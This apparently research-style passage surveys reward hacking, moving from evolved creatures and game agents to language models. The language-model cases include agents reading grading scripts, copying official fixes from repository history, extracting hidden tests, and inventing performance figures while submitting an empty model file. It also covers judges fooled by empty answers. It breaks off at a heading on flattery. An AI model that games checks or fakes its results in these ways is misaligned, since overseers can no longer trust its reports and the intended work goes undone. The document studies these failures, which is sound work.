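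If the set of policies is finite, as it is when the agent never acts at random, Skalse and colleagues showed that every true reward has an unhackable proxy that ranks the policies differently from the true reward without making them all equal. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* corrects this theorem by adding a condition. Besides two policies differing in how often they take each action, these frequencies, plotted as one point for each policy, must not all lie on a single line. The proof constructs the proxy by gradually changing the true reward until some policies tie, so a designer who can't write down the true reward can't use this method to find a proxy.

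The potential-based bonus is consistent with the first theorem. From any given starting state, it changes every policy's return by the same amount, so it does not change their ranking.

The first theorem lets a designer be almost certain, before she even looks at her proxy, that it puts some pair of policies in the wrong order. This gives her a reason to expect trouble, but it does not identify an exploit or show that training will lead to one. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is "arguably too strict". For example, a policy that solved climate change but left the dishes dirty would make a dishwashing reward hackable, even though they think an agent is very unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. They add that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking, and that designers who took some care have usually been able to avoid hacking in practice.

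*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition closer to what designers worry about. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates it, the proxy must first correlate with the true reward under some reference policy, such as the one a company already uses. The proxy is hackable if the policy that maximizes it does worse on the true reward than the reference policy does. Misranking two mediocre policies is no longer enough to make a proxy hackable. But to apply this test directly, a designer has to know which policy maximizes the proxy, and she can't learn that just by reading the objective.

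### Programs whose results nobody can work out in advance

A broader argument for pessimism comes from the theory of computation. In 1936, the mathematician Alan Turing proved that no procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Later results extended this to almost any question about what a program computes, and showed that some computations have no shortcut much faster than carrying them out. Suppose a robot gets 1 point for correctly saying whether a particular program will ever stop. The rule is easy to understand, and the optimum is either "yes" or "no", but no general method gives the right answer for every program a designer might choose. According to this argument, if an objective this simple can have an unknowable optimum, people can't expect to foresee what maximizes the objectives they use in practice.

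This conclusion doesn't follow, because Turing's proof only rules out a single method that works for all programs. People can still know what many particular programs do. For example, a program that prints one word and then ends will stop. Similarly, no method finds the optimum of every objective in every environment, but the highest return in the miniature boat race follows from a fact about neighboring tiles. Designers can also choose objectives that they know how to analyze.

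The theorem also concerns programs with unlimited time and memory, whereas a training run has a fixed number of steps. In a small environment, a computer can check every case. Skalse and colleagues did this for an environment with two states and two actions, where an agent that never acts at random has only four policies. There are 24 ways to rank four policies without ties, and their software found that reward functions can produce exactly 12 of them. The limits Turing discovered also apply to the optimizer as well as the designer. If no feasible computation could find an exploit, training would find it only by luck.

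Ordinary objectives can still be hard to predict. Chess has a finite number of positions and "win the game" is a clear objective, but nobody knows whether White can force a win. The question is decidable, since a computer could in principle check every position, but there are far too many to check in practice, and nobody has found a proof that avoids checking them. Turing's theorem doesn't settle whether a racing game or a walking robot is more like chess or more like the miniature boat race, because that depends on the particular game or robot.

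## Cases from artificial evolution, games and robots

Comparing what designers expected from particular objectives with what they got can help show whether real objectives are more like chess or more like the miniature boat race. Many of the most detailed accounts are in the collection by Lehman and colleagues, who made the people behind each selected anecdote co-authors, so many of the designers helped tell their own stories. The anecdotes show how designers miss loopholes, but they can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

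Lehman and colleagues describe no designer who kept a dated list of predicted exploits, so we have to infer each designer's foresight from what they expected, what they measured and how they repaired the objective. Most missed either a constraint that seemed too obvious to write down or a fact about the environment that nobody knew. Some repaired one loophole and then missed another.

### Constraints nobody wrote down

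In 1994 Karl Sims published experiments in which he evolved virtual creatures made of jointed blocks, and the small neural networks that moved their joints. In some runs he wanted creatures that could travel over land, so his objective was average ground speed over a life of ten simulated seconds. He hoped for clever limbs or snake-like movement, but evolution produced tall, rigid creatures that fell over. Some of them somersaulted as they fell, which kept them moving longer.

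Sims wanted creatures that produced speed by their own movements, but his objective also counted speed from falling. When a rigid tower tips over without slipping, its center moves sideways by half the tower's height. A creature 20 meters tall (an invented figure) would therefore travel about 10 meters without using a muscle, averaging 1 meter per second over a 10-second life. A creature twice as tall would score twice as much.

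Sims closed the loophole by letting each creature collapse and settle before scoring began. This worked for towers, leaning poles and any other shape that could benefit from its height. He doesn't seem to have predicted the exploit. His web page about his videos, *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, mentions outtakes that show "unexpected methods of cheating".

Christian Gagné and his co-workers used evolution to design a system of lenses. Earlier researchers, using a different optimizer, had identified two families of designs as probably the best possible. The evolved design beat them by a factor of two and met every formal requirement, but one of its lenses was more than 20 meters thick because nobody had set a maximum thickness. The earlier search apparently had not revealed this gap. This is consistent with a general point made by Krakovna and colleagues: a poorer algorithm may miss the intricate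 solution that exposes a slight flaw in a specification, and so end up closer to what the designer wanted.

Marc Schoenauer used an evolutionary algorithm to try to infer the structure of the ground from the echoes of controlled explosions. The fitness function was a standard criterion in geology, based on how the waves align, and the evolved layouts scored so well that the experimenters were delighted. An expert then saw that the layouts were chaotic piles of many-sided rocks, which anyone with even a little experience of seismic data would have rejected.

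The expert recognized a bad solution on seeing it, but nobody had written down beforehand what would make one bad. Lehman and colleagues suggest that experts find some solutions so ridiculous that they don't think to exclude them. An optical engineer knows that a lens can't be 20 meters thick, but has probably never had a reason to say so. These designers knew enough to name the kind of failure in advance, but they seem not to have considered it.

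Software tests can leave out constraints in the same way, a problem that has since recurred with language models. GenProg repairs faulty programs by evolving changes to their code, and its fitness function is the number of tests a changed program passes. When researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried it on a faulty sorting program, their tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. They expected a program that sorted correctly, but GenProg produced one that always returned an empty list, which has no numbers out of order. The tests also needed to check that the output contained the same numbers as the input.

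In another experiment, the fitness function compared each program's output with the correct output, stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores, though they were clearly broken. One program had deleted the files, and the scoring code gave full marks when it had nothing to compare an output with, so the other programs got perfect scores too. In a third project, the researchers limited each program's processor time to stop programs that ran on and on. GenProg then produced programs that slept forever, which takes no processor time.

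Lehman and colleagues attribute these exploits to people writing tests with human programmers in mind. Someone repairing a sorting program won't throw away the list, so tests for people mainly have to catch honest mistakes. The researchers could have checked for all three exploits before any run, for example by giving the tests an empty list, though hindsight bias may make such checks seem more obvious than they were. Lehman and colleagues mention no attempt to search the tests for loopholes in advance. GenProg eventually produced properly repaired programs after the researchers changed the fitness functions or banned certain behaviors.

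### Facts about the environment that nobody knew

A tall tower would fall over in the real world too, but other exploits work only because a simulator or game behaves differently than its users believe.

Sims also evolved creatures to swim, using speed as the objective. Some reached unrealistic speeds by twitching small body parts very quickly. His simulator used Euler's method, which calculates the forces at the start of each short time step and treats them as constant until the next one. This is nearly accurate for a body part that swings slowly, but if the part reverses direction within a few steps, the errors can add energy that a real system would not have.

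The same method can fail quickly when applied to a weight on a spring. If the weight swings at ω radians per second and each step lasts Δt seconds, every step multiplies the weight's energy by 1 + (ωΔt)². With steps of a hundredth of a second, a weight that takes about six seconds per swing gains only 0.01 percent per step, so anyone who tested the method on slow movements would have thought it was fine. But a weight that swings eight times a second gains 25 percent per step and has more than nine times its starting energy after a tenth of a second.

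Creatures that Sims evolved for jumping exploited a different error, this one in the collision code. When they brought the corners of two of their own body parts together in a certain way, the error threw them into the air. After Sims patched these flaws, the creatures evolved other ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics.

By the time he published, Sims warned that evolving creatures would inevitably exploit any bug that leaked energy, and even rounding errors. Expecting trouble in this general way is the weakest degree of foresight. Lehman and colleagues report that experienced researchers develop better intuitions about evolution, but even they sometimes get comical results when they start work on a new simulation.

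Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots in a simulator that saved computing time by taking longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. Evolution shrank the robots to a few cells, and the steps became so long that the lowest cells sank into the ground between one step and the next. The simulator pushed them out with a strong corrective force, so the robots vibrated and drifted quickly across the ground. The researchers had deliberately linked the time step to body size, but they seem not to have considered that evolution could change the time step by changing the body. They raised the minimum size, increased the damping when a robot touched the ground, and changed how the simulator calculated the time step.

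In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software to control the machinery that stops aircraft landing on a carrier. The plane's hook catches a cable attached to two drums, and the software adjusts the pressure on the drums. A good solution had to stop the plane quickly but smoothly, with little stress on the aircraft, the hook, the cable and the pilot. Feldt thought this was difficult and expected to wait many generations, but he had nearly perfect solutions almost at once, even for heavy bombers. He could find no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he suspected the physics simulator. In the simulator, some solutions created a force too large for the computer to store. The number rolled over to zero, as an old odometer does when it runs out of digits, so a ruinous landing got a perfect score.

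Feldt had not foreseen the overflow, but he had a firm idea of how hard a legitimate solution would be, which helped him find the exploit quickly. Suspicions of an exploit can also be wrong. Babak Hodjat and his team evolved a set of rules for a logic problem and got a solution that seemed to have too few rules to work. They assumed it exploited a bug in the scoring, but when they tested it on every possible case, all the answers were correct. It needed fewer rules because it relied on the order in which the system evaluated them.

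Designers can also overlook a pattern they put into the environment. Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune wanted to evolve neural networks that could learn during their lifetimes which objects were food and which were poison. They randomly chose which objects were which in each generation so that evolution couldn't build in the answers. But the best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of their inputs. The researchers had always presented food and poison alternately, so a network could score well by eating every second object. Randomizing the order fixed the problem.

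The Atari game Q\*bert contained a bug that was much harder to know about. A team at the University of Freiburg evolved agents to play the game, using its score as the objective. One agent exploited a known bug. It lured an enemy into jumping off the platform with it, which earned points for killing the enemy but did not lose the agent a life, so it could repeat the trick until the time limit. Another agent found a bug that even the original developers of Q\*bert, who had made a different version, did not know about. After the agent completed the first level with a particular sequence of moves, the game did not advance to the next level. Instead, the platforms started to blink and the agent kept collecting points as it moved. This raised the best reported score for such systems from around 24,000 to nearly a million, although the game's counter restarts from zero after 99,999.

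The Freiburg team could have learned about the known bug before training. Players hadn't found the other one in decades, so carelessness can't explain why the team missed it. The team also couldn't have found it by reading the objective more closely, since the objective was just the score.

### Whether the designers understood their objectives

A skeptic could object that Feldt and the Freiburg team did not fully understand their objectives, because they did not understand the systems that calculated the scores. It therefore helps to separate flaws in the wording, where the exploit would score highly even in the environment the designer had in mind, from flaws in the environment, where the exploit works only because the real environment is different.

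| Exploit | What the designer took for granted | Would it work in the environment the designer had in mind? |
|---|---|---|
| Tall creature falls over | A fast creature propels itself | Yes |
| Lens over 20 meters thick | Any good design is possible to build | Yes |
| Program returns an empty list | The output contains the numbers from the input | Yes |
| Program deletes the target files | The files stay where they are | No |
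| Swimmer twitches at high speed | Movement can't create energy | No |
| Braking force overflows | The stored number equals the force | No |
| Q\*bert platforms blink and pay out points | Completing a level leads to the next one | No |

The table simplifies some cases. For example, the code that gave full marks when the target files were missing was part of the objective, so that experiment also had a flaw in the wording.

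The environmental flaws are weak evidence that a designer can know everything relevant and still miss an exploit, since these designers lacked a relevant fact. They better support the more practical claim Dharna and colleagues drew from CoastRunners, that designers have to analyze a rule together with its environment. Krakovna and colleagues see the same danger outside simulators. In their hypothetical example, the designers of a traffic-optimizing system wrongly assume that the routing infrastructure has no software bugs or security holes.

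The flaws in the wording come closer to supporting the stronger claim, because those designers already had the facts they needed. But there is no sign that they searched for exploits, so they may have been in the same position as Anna with her robot arm. Better evidence would come from people who knew how their whole environment worked, thought about what would happen in it, and were still wrong.

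*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI's game of hide-and-seek, in which two teams of agents were trained in a simulated world with walls, movable boxes and ramps. At each step, the hiders earned 1 point if all of them were hidden and lost 1 point if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers received the opposite. Agents also lost 10 points for straying too far outside the play area. A game lasted 240 steps, and for the first 40 percent of them the seekers couldn't move and nobody earned anything. Agents could grab boxes and ramps and lock them in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it.

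After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to use ramps to jump into the shelters. About 10 million games later, the hiders were moving the ramps to the edge of the play area and locking them there. The researchers believed this would be the last stage, because the seekers seemed to have lost their only tool. But after 380 million games in total, the seekers began to bring a box to one of the locked ramps, climb the ramp onto the box, and ride the box to the shelter. The hiders responded by locking all the boxes before they built anything.

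Two rules in the game let the seekers ride boxes. An agent could push itself in any direction even when off the ground, and a box moved with any agent holding it. An agent standing on a box could therefore hold it and push itself forward, and the box would move too. Each rule seems harmless alone. OpenAI wrote that it "did not know our environment supported" some of the strategies, and Bowen Baker told Quanta Magazine, "We were not expecting that to happen".

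This case is stronger evidence than a report of surprise because the researchers had a specific expectation about how the game would develop, and it was wrong. However, they reported that expectation only afterwards. They also wanted to see new strategies, so they had little reason to look for ways to break into a shelter. It isn't clear that box surfing was an exploit. The researchers wanted seekers that found hiders, and these seekers did, though they travelled in a way that no real box would allow.

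A short trial run would not have revealed the surfing. With the standard settings, it took 132.3 million games and 34 hours of training for hiders to start locking the ramps away. Surfing appeared only after nearly three times as many games.

### The flipped brick

Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a Lego brick and stack it on another within 7.5 seconds. An agent moving at random almost never stacks the bricks, so it learned nothing from a reward for stacking alone. They added shaping rewards for reaching the brick and for grasping it. The published reward function counts the brick as grasped when it is at least 3 centimeters above the table, which Popov and colleagues say "is only possible if the arm is holding the brick".

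At one point while designing the reward, the researchers measured the brick's height from the wrong part, which Krakovna and colleagues identify as the bottom face. Flipping the brick raises that face, so the agent learned to flip the brick instead of picking it up. The flaw was in the wording of the reward, not in the simulator, because flipping a real brick would also raise its bottom face.

Krakovna and colleagues' retelling makes the height of the bottom face sound like the whole objective. Popov and colleagues list the flip as one of several "unexpected failure cases" they encountered during design. The final version stacked the bricks in 95.5 percent of 1,000 trials. Like Carla, Popov and colleagues fixed the rule after seeing the exploit, so their lack of foresight did no lasting harm.

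Another of their failures may not have been a loophole. The agent did not stack the brick, because it would have lost the grasping reward before it began to receive the stacking reward. In the published version, holding the brick for all 150 steps could earn at most 150 × 0.25 = 37.5 points from the grasping reward, while agents that reliably stacked it earned more than 100 in total. If the values were similar when the failure occurred, stacking was still the better behavior, as the designers intended, and their mistake was expecting the agent to learn it.

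Like the brick's designers, Antoine Cully and colleagues relied on a belief about what was impossible. They evolved gaits for a six-legged robot so that it could keep walking after damage, searching for the fastest gait for every combination of how often each foot touched the ground. They thought the robot couldn't walk without its feet touching the ground, but evolution produced one that flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. This was a legitimate solution, unlike flipping the brick, but in both cases the designers seem to have ruled something out because they couldn't think of a way to do it.

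Krakovna and colleagues suggest a fuller rule, which requires the brick's top face to be above its bottom face and its bottom face to line up with the top face of the other brick. They note that it is easy to miss one of these conditions. Popov and colleagues also found a way to train without the shaping rewards. They started training attempts at various points along successful runs by an already trained controller, so the arm often began close to the goal. It then learned the whole task within 1 million steps, with a reward only for stacking.

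### Repairs that missed the next loophole

Peter Krcah used a different simulator from Sims to breed creatures that could jump as high as possible. His first objective scored each creature by the greatest height its center of gravity reached. The runs produced creatures about 15 centimeters tall that jumped about 7 centimeters off the ground. But they occasionally produced tall towers that didn't move at all, since a tower's center of gravity is already high. Sims had found the same general kind of failure years earlier, when tall bodies used their height to score well.

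Krcah then rewarded the height reached by whichever block had been lowest at the start. The lowest block of a motionless tower stays on the ground, so towers no longer scored highly. To his surprise, some creatures in the next runs appeared to jump nearly ten times as high. When he watched them, he saw that they were not jumping. Each had a "head" of a few large blocks on top of a long, thin pole. The creature kicked the foot of the pole off the ground, fell head first, and swung its foot high into the air.

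Krcah had assumed in the repair that the lowest block would stay the lowest. Krcah could instead have measured whichever block was lowest at each moment, and the somersault would have earned little, because the head comes down as the foot goes up. Sims had scored jumps by the height of the creature's lowest part, which seems to be the same rule.

William Punch and a group of physicists used an evolutionary algorithm to search for new low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, similar to the buckyball, a hollow cage of 60 atoms. The fitness function was the physicists' well-tested model of the forces between carbon atoms. Evolution found an arrangement with very low energy in which all the atoms were at the same point in space. When the physicists asked why the algorithm had violated the laws of physics, Punch's team asked why the model had allowed it. The physicists patched the model to prevent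 this, but the next run produced low-energy arrangements that violated a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

Presumably they had tested the model on arrangements that resemble real carbon, where it worked well. Their patch excluded the one impossible arrangement they had seen, but the model could still go wrong on others. Sims's repair to his walking experiments was broader, because letting every creature settle first removed the advantage of falling for all body shapes, including those he hadn't yet seen.

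Charles Ofria made both kinds of repair to his experiment. He worked with digital organisms, computer programs that copy themselves. They evolved without a written fitness function, since those that copied themselves faster left more descendants. An organism could speed up its copying by performing certain computing tasks. Ofria wanted to study a different advantage, robustness to harmful mutations, so he tried to prevent any improvement in copying speed.

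To stop copying speeds from rising, Ofria made the system pause whenever a mutation occurred and measure the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment. The system deleted mutants that were faster than their parents and returned the rest to the population. Ofria expected this to work, and copying speeds stayed constant at first, but later they began to climb.

After some confusion, Ofria discovered that the test environment always gave the organisms the same inputs. Some mutants stopped copying themselves when they received those inputs, so they passed the test. They then copied themselves faster than their parents in the normal environment, where the inputs varied. Ofria fixed this by giving the test random inputs with the same distribution as in the normal environment, so that organisms could no longer tell the two apart by their inputs.

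This helped, but copying speeds kept rising. Some organisms had evolved to choose randomly whether to perform a task. For example, a mutant that performs a task half of the time has an even chance of surviving the test by not performing it. If it survives, it performs the task half of the time in the normal environment and copies itself faster than its parent did. Since the system tested an organism only when a mutation occurred, exact copies of a survivor inherited the advantage without facing another test.

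Ofria showed more foresight than most of the other designers. He knew from the start which outcome he had to prevent and built a check for it, but he twice failed to foresee a way around the check. His third attempt worked. He tracked copying speeds along each line of descent in the normal environment and eliminated any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors. Because there was no longer a separate test, organisms could not survive by behaving differently during one.

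## Cases from the training of language models

Ofria's organisms passed a test by behaving differently during it, and language models can also pass a test without doing the work it is meant to check. After training a model on large amounts of text, developers usually train it further with reinforcement learning. The model writes an answer, a *grader* scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The grader may be a short program or another language model, and this affects how much of the objective a designer can read.

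### Three kinds of grader

Tests written as code are the easiest objectives to read. A test runs the model's program on some input and checks the result, so a designer can read every line of the test, as GenProg's users could have done with their sorting tests.

Code can't check the answer to an open-ended medical question, so developers may use a *rubric*, a list of criteria in ordinary language. Another language model, called the judge, decides which criteria an answer meets. A designer can't tell from reading the rubric how the judge will apply each criterion.

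When the reward comes from a *learned reward model*, designers have no written rule to check for loopholes. They collect human ratings of many answers, train a model to predict them, and use its predictions as the reward. The objective consists of the model's numerical weights, which nobody can read as a rule. Designers can still expect such objectives to fail under heavy optimization. *RubricArmor* (2026) cites a 2023 finding by Gao and colleagues that optimizing a learned reward model beyond a certain point lowers the score from a "gold" reward model, which stands in for the true objective. Because nobody wrote these objectives, surprises under them are weak evidence about how well people understand objectives they wrote themselves.

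| Grader | Who wrote the objective | What a designer can read | A typical exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written as code | Programmers, often for another purpose | Every line | Copying the official solution |
| Rubric applied by a judge | People or another model | The criteria, but not how the judge applies them | Mentioning everything, accurately or not |
| Learned reward model | Nobody | Only the scores it gives | Flattering the user |

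### Looking up the answer

Much of the training material for programming comes from real software projects. As *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) explains, developers copy a project's repository, which contains its files and a record of past changes, and reset it to a date before someone fixed a particular bug. The model receives a description of the bug and must fix it. Its reward depends on hidden tests that fail on the old code and pass once the bug is gone. The programmers who fixed the bug often wrote the tests, so the training designers choose this objective rather than write it, as OpenAI did with the CoastRunners score.

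A language model trained to write code that passes tests can change or delete the tests, write code that recognizes the test inputs and returns the expected results, or make its program exit early with a signal that means success. These exploits are well known, so anyone who sets up such training today can check for them in advance.

Another exploit is to look up the official fix. Resetting a repository to an earlier date doesn't always delete the later history, which may contain the fix. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes how models found such fixes in a team's early training and evaluation runs. On a task from the web framework Django, the model retrieved the official fix with a command that displays past changes, then edited the faulty function. In another set of tasks, it copied the missing code from a folder of files that the project had generated earlier. In a third set, it recovered the code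 from a parallel copy of the source, then repaired the errors this caused.

Better tests would not have helped. The designers wanted a model that could work out repairs for itself, but code copied from the official solution should pass any fair test. The team instead removed the revealing history, the generated files, the installed copies of the projects and the parallel source folders from the environment. It also protected the test files from changes. None of the three exploits the team illustrates involved changing tests, so it may have added this protection in anticipation of an exploit rather than in response to one.

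By 2025 it was publicly known that a model could find solutions in a project's history. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi et al., 2025) cited a report that Claude Sonnet 4, a model from Anthropic, had looked ahead at later changes containing the solutions to tasks in SWE-bench, a widely used collection of bug-fixing tasks. A designer who knew of the report could have predicted the exploit in her own environment and searched for other copies of the missing code before training.

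The same paper mentions a Sakana AI system meant to speed up programs for graphics chips. It achieved a hundredfold speedup by exploiting the evaluation code to bypass the check for correct results. The designers could have read that code, so ignorance of a game's or simulator's hidden workings does not explain this case. A hundredfold speedup might justify the kind of suspicion Feldt had about his aircraft brakes.

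### A measurement that depends on how one counts cheating

Exploits also cause trouble when evaluators measure what a finished model can do. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people need for tasks that the model completes half of the time.

METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment or using strategies that the task forbids. It detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same software setup. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

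| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks |

METR had foreseen this kind of failure, since its standard method already had a rule for cheating. But an evaluator who expects cheating can catch some of it and still not know the right estimate, which depends on whether the model could have solved the same tasks without cheating. Counting the cheating attempts as failures assumes that it couldn't, counting them as successes assumes that it could, and discarding them leaves no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR considers none of the three resulting estimates robust.

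### Known loopholes that stay open

Designers sometimes leave open a loophole they could easily close. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 models from four companies on tasks such as analyzing logs and training small predictive models. The basic version of the tasks imitates common practice by leaving the grading scripts and some revealing files where the model can read them, and Thaman added no further weaknesses.

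In one task the model had to find certain ID numbers in a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight steps. OpenAI's o3 model listed the available files, found an index that already contained the IDs, and copied them in two steps. In another task the model had to train a predictive model and report its performance. The checker confirmed only that the report contained three performance figures and that a model file existed. DeepSeek's R1-Zero model read the checker, invented plausible figures and submitted an empty file. As with GenProg's empty list, the check would have caught some honest mistakes, but a model could pass it without doing the task.

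Thaman then hardened the environment by randomizing intermediate results, verifying each step, protecting the grading files and limiting which files the model could read. The exploit rate fell from 6.5 to 0.8 percent, while the share of tasks completed barely changed, from 83.2 to 82.8 percent. Thaman calls these measures technically straightforward but rare in public benchmarks. Most of the exploits therefore relied on weaknesses that a designer could have closed without new insight.

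The small remainder doesn't show that designers can foresee nearly every loophole. Thaman's software detects exploits with fixed rules for six known categories, and the hardening targets many of the same weaknesses, so an exploit that nobody had imagined might not appear in either rate. Thaman read 50 runs that the software had not flagged and found no missed exploits, but that is a small sample for behavior this rare.

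Models also differ in how often they use an open loophole. On the standard tasks, the exploit rate ranged from zero for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. When Thaman made the honest work harder without changing the available exploits, the rate rose for all 13 models. For o3 it rose from 11.8 to 19.6 percent. The rises for the two Claude models, to 1.8 and 1.2 percent, are too small to be reliable individually. The pattern is still a problem for designers like Carla, who rely on short trials, because a model that leaves a loophole alone on easy tasks could use it on harder ones.

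### Tests that reject correct solutions

Tests can also be too strict. SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its bugs from 12 Python projects and uses the tests that accompanied the original fixes. OpenAI found that some of these tests rejected correct repairs and that some bug descriptions were too vague. In 2024 it asked experienced software engineers to review 1,699 of the problems, with three independently reviewing each one, and released 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. When OpenAI introduced this set, it named over-specific tests as one of the main weaknesses of the original, so it knew what kind of flaw to look for.

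The original review of SWE-bench Verified missed many flaws in the benchmark's problems. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every flaw they reported. The audit found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 82 problems (59.4 percent).

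In 49 problems, the tests required the solution to be written in a particular way. For example, one set of tests loads a function called `get_annotation`, which the bug description doesn't mention, so a correct fix fails if it doesn't create a function with that name. In another 26 problems, the tests checked for features that the description left out. One description covers a single bug in a mathematical function, but the original programmer fixed three bugs at once and the tests check all three. The remaining 7 problems had other flaws.

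SWE-bench Verified is better evidence about human foresight than most of the cases from evolution and games. The designers in those cases may never have searched for flaws. OpenAI's reviewers were competent, knew what kind of flaw to look for and could read every line of the tests, but at least 82 of the 500 problems they approved, or 16 percent, were flawed. To approve a test, a reviewer has to think of the correct solutions that other people might write, just as a designer looking for loopholes has to think of wrong ones. The later auditors had an advantage, because they could start from the problems that o3 had failed.

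But these flaws are not loopholes in the usual sense, because a test that rejects good work does not itself give anyone an undeserved high score. The audit also gives little evidence of how many loopholes the set contains, because OpenAI chose to audit the problems that models often failed, and a test that accepts bad work makes a problem look solved.

The strict tests gave an advantage to models that remembered the official fixes. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem description did not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning mentioned that Django might have added this parameter around version 4.1, so it apparently remembered the release notes. A programmer without that memory could have fixed the bug correctly and still failed the tests. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2,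 Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce details of some problems or their official fixes. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the set.

### Rubrics that reward mentioning things

With a rubric, either the judge or the criteria may be at fault. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated these two sources of error. They trained a small language model on medical and science questions, each with its own weighted list of criteria. When all the weights are positive, as they were in this data, the reward is

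R = (w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + wₙgₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Here w is the weight of a criterion, and g is 1 if the judge decides the answer meets it and 0 if not. The reward is therefore the share of the available points that the answer earns.

To measure the judge's errors, Mahmoud and colleagues had three stronger models apply the same criteria to the same answers. They then calculated the share of criteria the judge had just begun to credit for which all three models rejected the credit. With a cheap judge, GPT-4o-mini, this share rose during training from 39 to 65 percent on medical questions and from 63 to 75 percent on science questions. With a better judge, it stayed between 15 and 28 percent and did not rise.

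The most common error, about a third of the total, was to give credit for a criterion with several parts when the answer met only some of them. The judge made this error even though the designers had instructed it, in the text of the objective, to consider all the parts of a criterion and give credit only if the answer met every one.

Mahmoud and colleagues then asked whether a good judge would be enough. They compared the medical model trained under the better judge with the same model before training. The three strong models chose the trained version on 85.8 percent of questions when they used the rubric, but chose the untrained version on 78.4 percent when they compared the answers without it. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

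The likely explanation is how the rubrics were weighted. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, carried 90.2 percent of the weight, while criteria that check whether claims are true or that forbid something carried only 8.6 percent. For example, a rubric might give 1 point for each of nine facts and 1 point for making no false claims. A short, accurate answer with five of the facts would earn 6 of the 10 points, and a long answer with all nine facts and several false claims would earn 9.

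Anyone who added up the weights could have predicted long answers that mention as much as possible. But a language-model pipeline had generated the rubrics for more than 30,000 training questions, so probably no one read them all. People write lopsided rubrics too. In HealthBench, a set of medical questions with rubrics written by physicians, criteria of the first type carry 76.1 percent of the weight. It is easier to list what a good answer should contain than all the ways an answer can mislead.

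These results come from one training run per setup, and language models, not people, made the final judgments of quality. The comparison of weights with behavior also shows only a correlation. Still, the exploit doesn't depend on a hidden bug, and it would presumably work even if the judge applied every criterion perfectly.

### Judges that accept empty answers

A judge can also fail in ways unrelated to the rule it is applying. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, were training a model on questions with known answers. The judge received the question, the correct answer and the model's response, and decided whether the response was correct. During one run, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 *tokens* (words or pieces of words) because the model had learned to write only an opening phrase such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the judge consistently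 accepted.

The rule in this case was clear and correct, but the judge was flawed, and the researchers discovered this only when the training collapsed. They then tested a range of judges on ten worthless responses, including phrases such as "Thought process:", single punctuation marks and a blank space. On one set of general questions, Qwen2.5-72B, the judge from the failed run, accepted "Thought process:" 67 percent of the time. GPT-4o accepted it 28.9 percent of the time and Claude 4 0.5 percent. Lyu and colleagues also studied worthless answers of this kind.

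The designers could have submitted an empty answer to the language model grader before training. This would have taken a few minutes, as would giving GenProg's tests an empty list. They may not have tried it because an intelligent human grader would never accept a blank page. A language model that grades most real answers well can still make mistakes that no competent person would make, so a designer who imagines a human applying her rule may look for the wrong exploits.

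To fix the exploit, Zhao and colleagues cut 20,000 model answers down to their first sentences, labeled these fragments as wrong and used them in training two new judges. The new judges rejected nearly all of the ten test responses, including single symbols and the word for "solution" in other languages, even though none of these responses was among the fragments. On a second set of questions, however, the larger judge still accepted a lone comma 5.1 percent of the time.

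A designer who knows that a judge has a flaw may still not know whether training will exploit it. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately planted flaws by adding 0.5 points to a judge's score whenever an answer had a particular feature. The four features were certain words, phrases of blessing, a specific format and self-praise. They tested each one on two sets of tasks, and in six of the eight combinations the model learned to exploit the bonus, starting after 68 to 478 training steps. In the other two it never did. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model rarely produced those features by itself and would have needed longer to discover that they raised its score.

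Where the model did find the bonus, the damage could be large. On health questions, the model's benchmark score was 42.8 before training. Training with the ordinary judge raised it to 47.4, while training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. The planted flaw imitates a real one. Several teams have reported models that learned to praise their own answers, flatter the reader or write at unnecessary length. Mahmoud and colleagues mention one such team, which proposed extra criteria to discourage the long self-evaluations its models had begun to write.

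### Flattery in GPT-4o

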